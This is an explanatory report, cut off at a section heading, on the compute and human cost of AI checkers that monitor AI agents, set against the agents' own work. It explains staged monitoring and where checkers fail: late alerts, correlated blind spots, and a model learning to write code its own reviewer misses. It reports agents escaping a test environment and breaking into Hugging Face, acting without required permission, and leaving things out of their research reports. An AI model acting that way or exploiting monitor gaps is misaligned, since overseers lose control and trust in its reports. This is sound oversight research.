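# The cost of using AI to check AI agents, compared with the cost of the agents' own work

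## What it costs to check an AI agent, and how to measure it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code execution or a web browser. Companies use agents to write software, handle applications and run experiments, and the agents now do more work than people can review. They also act more directly than they used to. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that, between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or make payments grew from 27% to 65%. Developers have therefore turned to checkers, which are AI systems that examine an agent's output, actions, reasoning or internal activity for errors or misconduct. Every check uses computing power that could have gone into more of the agents' own work.

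The affordability of this arrangement depends partly on the cost of a good check. There may be an in-principle asymmetry between doing a task and checking it, a difference in difficulty that holds however much anyone spends. If checking is easier, a good check could stay cheap even as agents improve. But competition may still push an organisation's monitoring budget, the compute, money and staff time it devotes to checking its agents, below the cost of a good check, even when that cost is modest. Serious problems get through whether good checks are too expensive or organisations are unwilling to pay for them. Better checkers would fix only the first problem, and the second calls for rules or agreements about spending.

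### What happens in a run, and what a checker can examine

A run starts with an instruction. The model reads it, writes some reasoning, and then requests a tool, such as a command to run a program. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until it gives a final answer. Models process text as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and an agent usually reads more tokens than it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) represents agent requests as having 25 or 128 input tokens for each output token.

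An agent's finished output, such as a code change or a report, is the shortest thing to check. But a flawless report won't show that the agent copied a password file while writing it, so a checker also needs the record of the agent's actions. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, can show the purpose of an ambiguous action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably a checker can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that plans to cheat is more monitorable if it writes the plan down.

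A checker can also look at internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it runs. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers, and it adds very little arithmetic because the model has already computed them. But a company that rents an agent over the internet normally sees only text, so probes are mainly useful to whoever runs the model.

Developers combine these methods in staged screening, which runs a cheap check on everything and more expensive checks only on what it flags. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI starts with probes, then passes suspicious cases to a model that reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Cases that still look wrong go to an investigating agent that can reconstruct the whole sequence of events and run its own code.

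A checker can approve each action before the agent takes it, or review the record afterwards. Approval in advance can prevent harm but makes the agent wait, while a later review doesn't slow the agent but may come after some damage has happened. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, which summarises an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both check their internal coding agents after the session ends. OpenAI's review arrives about 30 minutes later. A warning can therefore arrive after someone has merged the agent's code.

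How much a late alert matters depends on how fast the harm happens. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the records through its new checking system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That would have been soon enough in this case, but not if an agent had deleted a database with one command.

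### Why reading is cheaper than writing

A model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token it reads as for each token it writes. According to Epoch AI, each token takes one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter. (Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model, and many large models use only a fraction of them for any one token.) The model also does some arithmetic to relate each token to the text before it, and the amount grows with the length of that text.

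Reading costs less in practice because a model can process all the tokens of an incoming text in parallel. The chips fetch the parameters from memory once and use them on thousands of tokens. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the parameters again for each. Epoch AI analysed Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. One fetch moves 500 gigabytes and takes roughly 0.9 milliseconds. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and want 1,000 back, then by Epoch AI's idealised formulas the rack reads all the input in about 100 milliseconds and writes the answers in about 920. Writing a token therefore takes about seventy times as long as reading one. With 870 users sharing each fetch, the factor drops to about twelve. Providers narrow the gap further by reading one batch of text while writing answers to another.

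At current prices, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* lists $3 and $15 for Gemini 4 Neon. All three companies charge far less for cached input, which is text whose intermediate results the provider has kept from an earlier reading. Cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.20 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.15 for Gemini 4 Neon.

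Running a model faster costs more. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modelled the trade-off between the cost of a token and the rate at which a model can produce tokens one after another. On Anthropic's price list, a fast mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as quickly costs twice as much. The extra speed may be worth paying for when the agent has to wait for the checker before every action, but a checker that reviews the previous day's records can run slowly and cheaply.

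Long transcripts are also expensive to check. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second in reply to prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if the prompts were 128,000 tokens long. A checker could save money by reading a long run in pieces, but it might miss misconduct that shows only across many steps.

### The overhead ratio

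The overhead ratio is the compute spent on checking divided by the compute of the work being checked, so 0.2 means 20% extra. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

overhead ratio = f × s × (1 + t)

Here f is coverage, the share of the agent's activity that any checker examines. The checker's size relative to the agent's is s, best measured in active parameters, and t is the number of tokens of reasoning the checker writes for each token it reads. If a run contains L tokens, the agent processes each one once, using L units of arithmetic. The checker reads f × L tokens and writes t times as many, using s units of arithmetic per token. Dividing the checker's total by L gives the formula.

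Suppose that the checker writes one token for every four it reads, so that t = 0.25.

| Checker | f | s | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the agent, reads everything | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One-tenth the size, reads everything | 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Same size, reads 5% of activity | 0.05 | 1 | about 0.06 |

Checking can more than double the bill or add so little that most organisations would hardly notice. The cost of a staged system is the sum of the costs of its stages. If a checker one-tenth the agent's size reviews everything and a full-sized one reviews the 5% that it flags, checking costs about 19% as much as the agent's own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates roughly 20% for the company's own system.

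Small checkers are easy to find. The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, one-eightieth of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, although price is only a loose guide to size. The ratio can also be well above 1.25. An investigator that reruns the agent's tests and writes as much as it reads has a t of 1 or more.

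The formula counts arithmetic operations, and a customer's bill can show a quite different ratio. In an invented example, an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra takes 100 steps, and its transcript grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, of which the agent wrote 20,000. Writing costs $0.80 and reading the new material costs $0.64. The agent also rereads the transcript so far at each step, which adds up to about 5 million cached tokens and costs another $2.00, for a total of $3.44. A second copy of the same model that reads the transcript once at the end, again with t = 0.25, costs $1.80, or 52% of the agent's bill. If the checker instead examines every step before it takes effect, it must also reread the transcript each time, which raises its bill to about $3.80, or 110% of the agent's. Both checkers have an overhead ratio of 1.25 under the formula, but checking in advance costs about twice as much money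 as checking afterwards, before any extra charge for faster processing.

The overhead ratio also doesn't measure how well a checker works. Measuring that takes two more quantities. Recall is the share of real problems that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. A checker with an overhead ratio of 0.01 isn't good value if its recall is 10%, because it misses 90% of real problems.

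### Costs outside compute

False alarms take up human reviewers' time. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten are seriously wrong, a checker with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate will flag nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless actions. At five minutes an alert, reading them all would take over 800 hours, or a full day's work for about a hundred people. Actual review teams read much less. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week from the company's checks on its coding agents. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. They add that reviewing an agent often takes expertise in its field. A reviewer of a flagged loan application, for example, has to decide whether the agent's judgement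 was defensible or discriminatory.

A false alarm can also stop useful work. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. False alarms affect customers too. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, the system often passes it to a less capable model, even if the person asking has a legitimate purpose.

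Checking an agent's work after the fact also requires records. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use, the cost of storing and processing the logs would become impractical, and the records would still be incomplete because other companies hold some of the data and do not share it. They recommend logging selectively and checking high-stakes agents more heavily than those that summarise meetings.

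### When larger budgets favour the checker

If an agent puts effort into getting misconduct past its checker, the overhead ratio is no longer a complete measure. The relevant measure is then the offence-defence balance, which is how much checkers must spend to stop misconduct relative to what an agent must spend to get it past them. The concept comes from the study of war, and *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gave it a general form. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the attacker's expected success. For a chosen level of success S*, the balance is D divided by the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*. A larger number means an easier attack.

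Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio between attack spending and the defence spending it offsets can change as both sides spend more. Some earlier definitions implied a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million must offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example of a changing ratio is a border wall. An attacker can walk through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as good as a wall along half of it.

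They find the same pattern in a model of software flaws. A program has N flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random, in proportion to their effort. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker has on average A × (N − D) / N usable flaws. With ten flaws in the program, that is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. Raising effort equally on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses most of the flaws, and helps the defender later, once it finds most of them.

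Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together guarantee this pattern, and two of them may not hold for AI checkers. First, full coverage of any one point must be enough to defeat an attack there, which for a checker means recall close to 100% when it checks as thoroughly as it can. If recall levels off at 95%, some residual risk (the chance of serious harm that remains after checking) will persist at any budget. Second, the defender must have the resources to cover every point fully, and each new agent adds activity to cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably does not meet the conditions.

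Honest mistakes are simpler, because an agent that misreads a spreadsheet is not trying to hide the error. For these mistakes, recall and the overhead ratio are enough to calculate the cost of a given level of protection.

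## The case that checking will stay much cheaper than the work

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation". A football fan can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a shopper can compare two phones without being able to build one. Companies spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it, and Leike argues that they would not bother otherwise. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). A sudoku may take many attempts to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. If most of agents' work is like this, the overhead ratio can stay far below 1 however capable the agents become.

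### Why a solution can be easier to check than to find

Much of the work of solving a hard problem goes into failed attempts, which a checker can skip. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take a computer longer than anyone can wait, but checking a proposed answer only requires multiplying the factors together. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of the internet depends on this difference.

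Computer scientists describe such problems with a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the question is whether a sudoku has a solution, the certificate is a correctly filled grid. The definition puts no limit on how long it takes to find the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems have no polynomial-time solution, and Leike counts this as formal support for the view that checking work is easier than doing it.

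A mathematical result from 2026 shows that checking can cost far less than the work itself. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, states that every polynomial formula of a certain well-behaved kind has another polynomial formula that undoes it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, the counterexample fits in a single post on X. A reader can check it by computing one determinant, which always equals −2, and confirming that the formula sends different points to the same place.

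The definition of NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers, though. One failing test proves that a program has a bug, but there may be no short proof that it has none.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Some checks take little computation even without a certificate. Suppose an untrusted system multiplies two matrices (square grids of numbers) A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a grid C. The ordinary method takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications, and repeating it to check C would double the computation.

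The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that takes less computation. The checker picks a column r of n random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then A by that product, and compares the result with C times r. If C is correct, the two columns always match. Multiplying a grid by a column takes about 2n² operations, so the three multiplications take about 6n².

If C is wrong, at least one entry in some row is wrong. With every other random number held fixed, switching the one that multiplies that entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's mismatch by a nonzero amount, so the mismatch can't be zero for both values. A wrong answer therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and passes all of twenty independent trials with probability below one in a million.

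For n = 10,000, twenty trials take about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 2 × 10¹² for ordinary multiplication, which gives an overhead ratio of 0.006. The guarantee also covers deliberate errors, as long as whoever planted them could not predict the random columns.

Faster ways of multiplying would shrink this advantage. The number of operations in the best possible method grows roughly as a power of n. Many researchers expected that power to be 2, which would have left the check with almost no advantage for large matrices. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published proofs, written by its models, that the power is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes an October paper that showed 9/4 was achievable and a November paper that ruled out anything lower.

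The check therefore still takes fewer operations than the multiplication for large enough matrices, but its advantage over the best possible method grows only as n^(1/4). At n = 10,000, that is a factor of 10 before constants, compared with 10,000 against the ordinary method. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the exact lower bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million at this size. Twenty trials of the check take 120n² operations, or 12 billion, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the check takes fewer operations than the best possible method. The result doesn't make multiplication faster in practice, so the check keeps its advantage over the ordinary method.

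### How a weak judge can check a strong system

Freivalds' test works because the checker chooses its random numbers after the other side has committed to an answer. An interactive proof extends this idea to a series of questions and answers, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. If the claim is false, the verifier will catch it with high probability, whatever the prover replies.

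*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reviews what a verifier can check by questioning a prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even if it runs for exponential time, provided the prover has unlimited computing power. Later "doubly efficient" proofs need only a polynomial-time prover, and the verifier takes much less time than the computation did. Related protocols called SNARKs are already widely used in practice.

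All of these methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation. An agent that drafts a contract relies on judgements about whether a clause is clear or fair, which nobody can write down as a program. Theorists model such judgements as answers from an oracle, a system whose workings nobody can inspect. The main theorems about interactive proofs fail once the computation can consult an oracle.

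Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by adding a second prover. They use debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In the simplest efficient version, prover A carries out the task and writes down every step. Prover B either accepts the record or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can point to it. In another version, A states where the computation stood at the halfway point and B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left, which takes about twenty rounds for a million steps.

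The theorems cover several settings. In the table, T is the number of steps in the task, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to a human. The entries show how costs grow, ignoring constant factors.

| Setting | Each honest prover's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, consistent human answers | T log T | S log T | Fixed number |
| Same, with separate copies of each prover to question | T log T | l log T | Fixed number |
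| Separate copies, human answers that vary at random | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
| Separate copies, consistent answers, prover A supplies its own solution | T | l log T | Fixed number |

K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgement. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Prover A excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks raters that one question and checks whether close to three-quarters of them find a clear flaw.

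Every version assumes that the provers can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument. The last row also takes A's solution as given, so its figures leave out the cost of finding it.

Debate reduces the judge's work, but prover B may have to work about as hard as A, which would roughly double the compute. The theorems are therefore much stronger evidence that a little human attention can check a lot of work than that checking needs little compute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extreme result on human attention. For a yes-or-no computation with s elementary operations, a judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, which is about 33 bits for a billion operations. This theorem assumes all-powerful provers.

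The second prover may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They prove that a single prover is enough when the computation is robust, meaning its result survives a small share of wrong answers from the oracle. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. If the result would survive errors in 1% of them, the number of spot-checks is about 100 times a constant, however many answers the full computation used. This version of the result assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That would help with noisy opinions, but some tasks are not robust, such as reviewing a contract in which one misplaced comma costs millions.

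### Mathematics that a machine can check

Formal proof comes closest to the ideal of costly work that can be checked mechanically. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. This check requires no AI or understanding of the subject.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. At the public price of GPT-6.2 Astra, those tokens would cost about $5.2 million. The written proof is 165 pages long, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. Another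 model then spent 17 hours translating the result into the proof-checking language Lean.

Translating the proof into Lean counts as checking, and it took about a fifth as long as the search. Hours are only a loose guide to compute, because many agents searched at once. Once a Lean version exists, anyone can rerun the check without repeating the search or trusting the model that found the proof.

### Why the price of checking may keep falling

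*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) applies the search argument to OpenAI's coding agents. Writing a correct change often means exploring many possibilities, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted guesses about what could break. If an agent tries ten designs and submits one, a checker looking for bugs can ignore the other nine, though a checker looking for misconduct may have to read them too. In the paper's tests, the reviewer caught many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the coding agent had used.

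A developer also gets a better checker when it trains a better agent. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for its coding agent and its code reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues expect both to become more intelligent together. OpenAI gives the model some extra training for reviews but doesn't have to build a second one from scratch. However, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz raises the risk that the model may learn to write code that its own reviews miss.

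Checkers can save money by reusing computation from the agent's run. Activation probes reuse the agent's internal numbers, and a checker that reads text can sometimes use cached input. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, reading the transcript made up $0.80 of the $1.80 review. If the provider still holds the agent's intermediate results for that exact text, the reading costs only $0.04, and the total cost of checking falls from 52% of the agent's cost to 30%.

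Tests can also be reused. Wei points out that reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but a good set of tests can check any number of attempts quickly. If a test suite costs $1,000 to write and is used for 10,000 checks, writing it adds ten cents to the cost of each check.

Checking may even pay for itself. Trębacz and colleagues judge a reviewer's comment by its expected net benefit:

net benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

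Suppose a review comment has a 50% chance of being right. A correct comment saves $400 in later repairs, a programmer spends $50 of working time looking into each comment, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage. The comment is then worth $200 − $50 − $10 = $140 on average. This leaves out compute, but a review costing $5 would still be worth running if only one review in twenty produced such a comment. Rare disasters could matter more. If one review in 10,000 prevents a $1 million failure, that adds an average of $100 to the value of each review.

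The cost of human time can be much higher than in this example. In the talk, Trębacz describes spending an hour on a comment that looked wrong before finding that the reviewer was right. At $150 an hour, that time reduces the comment's average value to $40. The calculation also works best for errors that cost the developer money. An agent that quietly copies a customer's data may cost the developer nothing for a long time, so savings on repairs won't necessarily pay for the checks that would catch it.

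### Work with no precise standard

Freivalds' test, Lean and a test suite all compare the work with a precise statement of what counts as correct. Wei's first condition for a task to be easy to verify is "objective truth", meaning agreement on what good solutions are. Wei accepts that many tasks don't meet all the conditions. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

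A precise standard can also differ from the one people care about. iXBT reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's matrix lower bound covers only calculations without division, while the written theorem allows division. Code reviewers face this problem all the time, because a change can pass every test and still not do what the developer wanted. OpenAI lets its reviewer read the whole codebase and run code, but Trębacz says the reviewer still has to guess what the developer intended.

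One answer is to write down more standards. Wei recommends preparing answer keys and tests before the work starts. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents of all kinds will come with checklists on which several AI models confirm that the facts are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. A checklist makes a vague question about quality more manageable, though confirming that an idea is new is much harder than looking up a date, because the model has to know what others have written.

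Leike argues that people can judge work with little effort even without a written standard. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. In an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so committees that accepted the same small share at random would also agree more often than not. But the real committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers that had earned the most prominent places, which is harder to explain by chance.

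In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike proposes having AI systems help human evaluators judge work that people can no longer judge alone. Leike concedes that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate, and that if nobody can safely run a piece of code, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In Leike's view, assisted evaluation only has to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, which could then find better methods. Leike doesn't expect it to keep working indefinitely as AI systems become more capable.

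## The case that thorough checking costs as much as the work

A checker can verify a sudoku or a matrix product cheaply because a correct answer is exactly defined. People who doubt that checking can be cheap in general argue that most agent tasks lack such a definition. To judge a research conclusion or a large code change, a checker may have to redo much of the work. Checking then costs nearly as much as the work itself, and more if the checker has to look more than once.

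### Work without a certificate

Suppose an agent analyses hospital records and concludes that a drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 60. No short calculation can confirm this. The checker has to find out whether the agent dropped any patients, rerun the analysis, and consider whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, blames part of the cost of checking on the way researchers present their work. An author knows which evidence supports which claim, but a paper written in prose leaves out many of the links and assumptions, so every checker, human or AI, has to reconstruct them. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, since a better model can write many more papers at little extra cost while each paper still needs its own check.

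Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested how much a checker can catch without repeating a calculation. Dong planted an error in copies of 74 correct results from scientific programs. In 49 cases, the error made the report, the results file and the log disagree, and a simple program that traces numbers to their sources caught all 49. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same false number in all three places, and the tracing program caught none. An AI checker caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. These calculations were small enough to do by hand. If the original calculation had run for a week on a thousand chips, repeating it could have cost as much as the first run.

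*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, suggests that when results are too expensive to reproduce routinely, a checker can instead audit whether anyone could reproduce them, for example by confirming that the random seeds and logs are available. This costs less, but a reproducible result can still be wrong.

Software has a similar problem. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program.

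Optimists can answer that even a complete rerun skips the failed attempts. If an agent tried fifty analyses of equal size and reported one, repeating that one costs about 2% as much as the original work. The saving shrinks if the agent chose an analysis that came out well by luck, because the checker then has to examine the other forty-nine too.

As a remedy, Ma proposes that authors record their claims, evidence and assumptions as a linked graph, which Ma calls a blueprint, so that a checker can examine one link at a time. The author does this extra work once, and every later checker benefits. Ma has built a prototype. An agent could keep such a record as it works, though writing it would add to the cost of the work.

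### Finding one flaw and ruling out all flaws

A flaw is usually easy to demonstrate once it has been found. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 216 of the 232 AI reviews that rejected a code change included a concrete demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced. There may be no comparable demonstration that a change is free of flaws. The question "is this program free of bugs?" belongs to a class of problems called co-NP, in which every "no" answer has a short proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class have no short proof for "yes".

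Ruling out flaws can also take more work than writing the code did. If a code change has 1,000 places where something could be wrong, checking each place once takes 1,000 checks. But some flaws appear only when two or three places interact, and there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An agent could hide a flaw in any one combination that the checker skips.

In the extreme case, no general method can check even easy work. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

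In practice, a developer doesn't have to accept every program. If the checker can't tell whether a program stops, the developer can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. Developers could also require short functions, standard libraries and a written reason for each step. This gives the agent more work and may rule out some good solutions that are hard to explain, but the checker no longer has to handle arbitrary programs.

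A more general reply is that a check only has to make serious misconduct unlikely to succeed. Audits miss some fraud, and people still find them useful. If a harmful plan takes ten steps and a checker has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, the plan gets through less than 3% of the time. A single-step plan gets through 70% of the time, so the reply is much stronger for a long campaign than for one command that deletes a database.

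Catching some missed flaws may also require no extra searching. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude Haiku at its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong changes. In 16 of those reviews, it had already done the expensive part, finding and naming the defect, but drew the wrong conclusion.

### Correct results reached the wrong way

A checker that looks only at the finished work can miss what the agent did to produce it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care. An agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker, and it must get the patient's permission before acting. Across 14 models, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke a rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common failure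 was acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but it did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of all its runs.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated customer service. About 27% of GPT-5's successes involved a violation, as did 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks.

Research agents can also leave things out of their reports. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that two automated research systems sometimes tested a method on part of the dataset, or on data they had generated themselves, without saying so in the papers they wrote. An AI auditor detected these problems far better when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. The checker therefore has to read a record that may be far longer than the finished work.

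Reading an agent's record still costs less than producing it if the checker is a small model, and some rules can be checked without AI. In BABA-Bench, Vasudevan and colleagues used software rather than an AI judge to compare each action with the permissions and evidence the agent had at that moment. However, experts first had to specify the prohibited actions for each case, and the researchers left another 134 rules out of the grade because applying them takes judgement.

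Many violations are also minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service runs with perfect scores and found that Claude often sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same step. The rules forbade this, but it didn't necessarily affect the outcome. An organisation could ignore such violations and spend its monitoring budget on serious ones, such as sharing medical records without consent.

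### Checkers with the same blind spots

If one check isn't enough, a developer can add a second. Two checkers that each miss 10% of problems together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same problems, they still miss 10% together, and the second checker has added nothing but cost. For cases in between, let q be the share that each checker misses and φ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical:

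share that both miss = q² + φ × q × (1 − q)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, for 1,000 pairs each labelled by 100 people. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% would both miss about 4.5%, so doubling the cost of checking would roughly halve the misses, rather than cut them tenfold as it would if the checkers' errors were independent.

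Kohli also calculated that the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the correlation between their errors. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Item difficulty explained little of the gap between nine votes and 2.2.

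Rereading by the same model has similar limits. Dong had GPT-5.6 Terra review short programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of them and eight readings caught 30.0%. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if their misses had been independent. The eight readings also flagged 16% of correct programs. Eight full readings by a checker the same size as the agent have an overhead ratio of 8, before counting the reasoning the checker writes.

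Besides similarity between readings, incomplete instructions also help explain these misses. Three families of models all failed to flag 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that the instructions for 44 of those 57 didn't specify what the hidden test required, and more compute can't recover a requirement that is missing from the instructions.

The overlap in errors may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same for more accurate models, and found more overlap between models from the same developer. Using checkers from several companies might therefore help, but the evidence is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different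 providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different type of AI judge may not avoid the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making decisions made many of the same errors, and that passing cases from one to the other gained little.

Optimists have some evidence that a second check is still worthwhile. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI models review 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

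Models can also catch some of their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written, each with a security flaw that an automated solver had proved was there. They recognised the danger in 70 of them.

The most encouraging result comes from combining an AI checker with ordinary code. Dong planted faults, such as mixed units or swapped columns, in 140 small tables of scientific data. A set of rules written from the data's documentation caught 92 of them, and an AI checker caught 65. Together they caught 112, close to the total of about 114 expected if their misses had been independent. The rules raised no false alarms and need almost no compute, but this approach works only where somebody can write them.

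### Verification as a cost in human time

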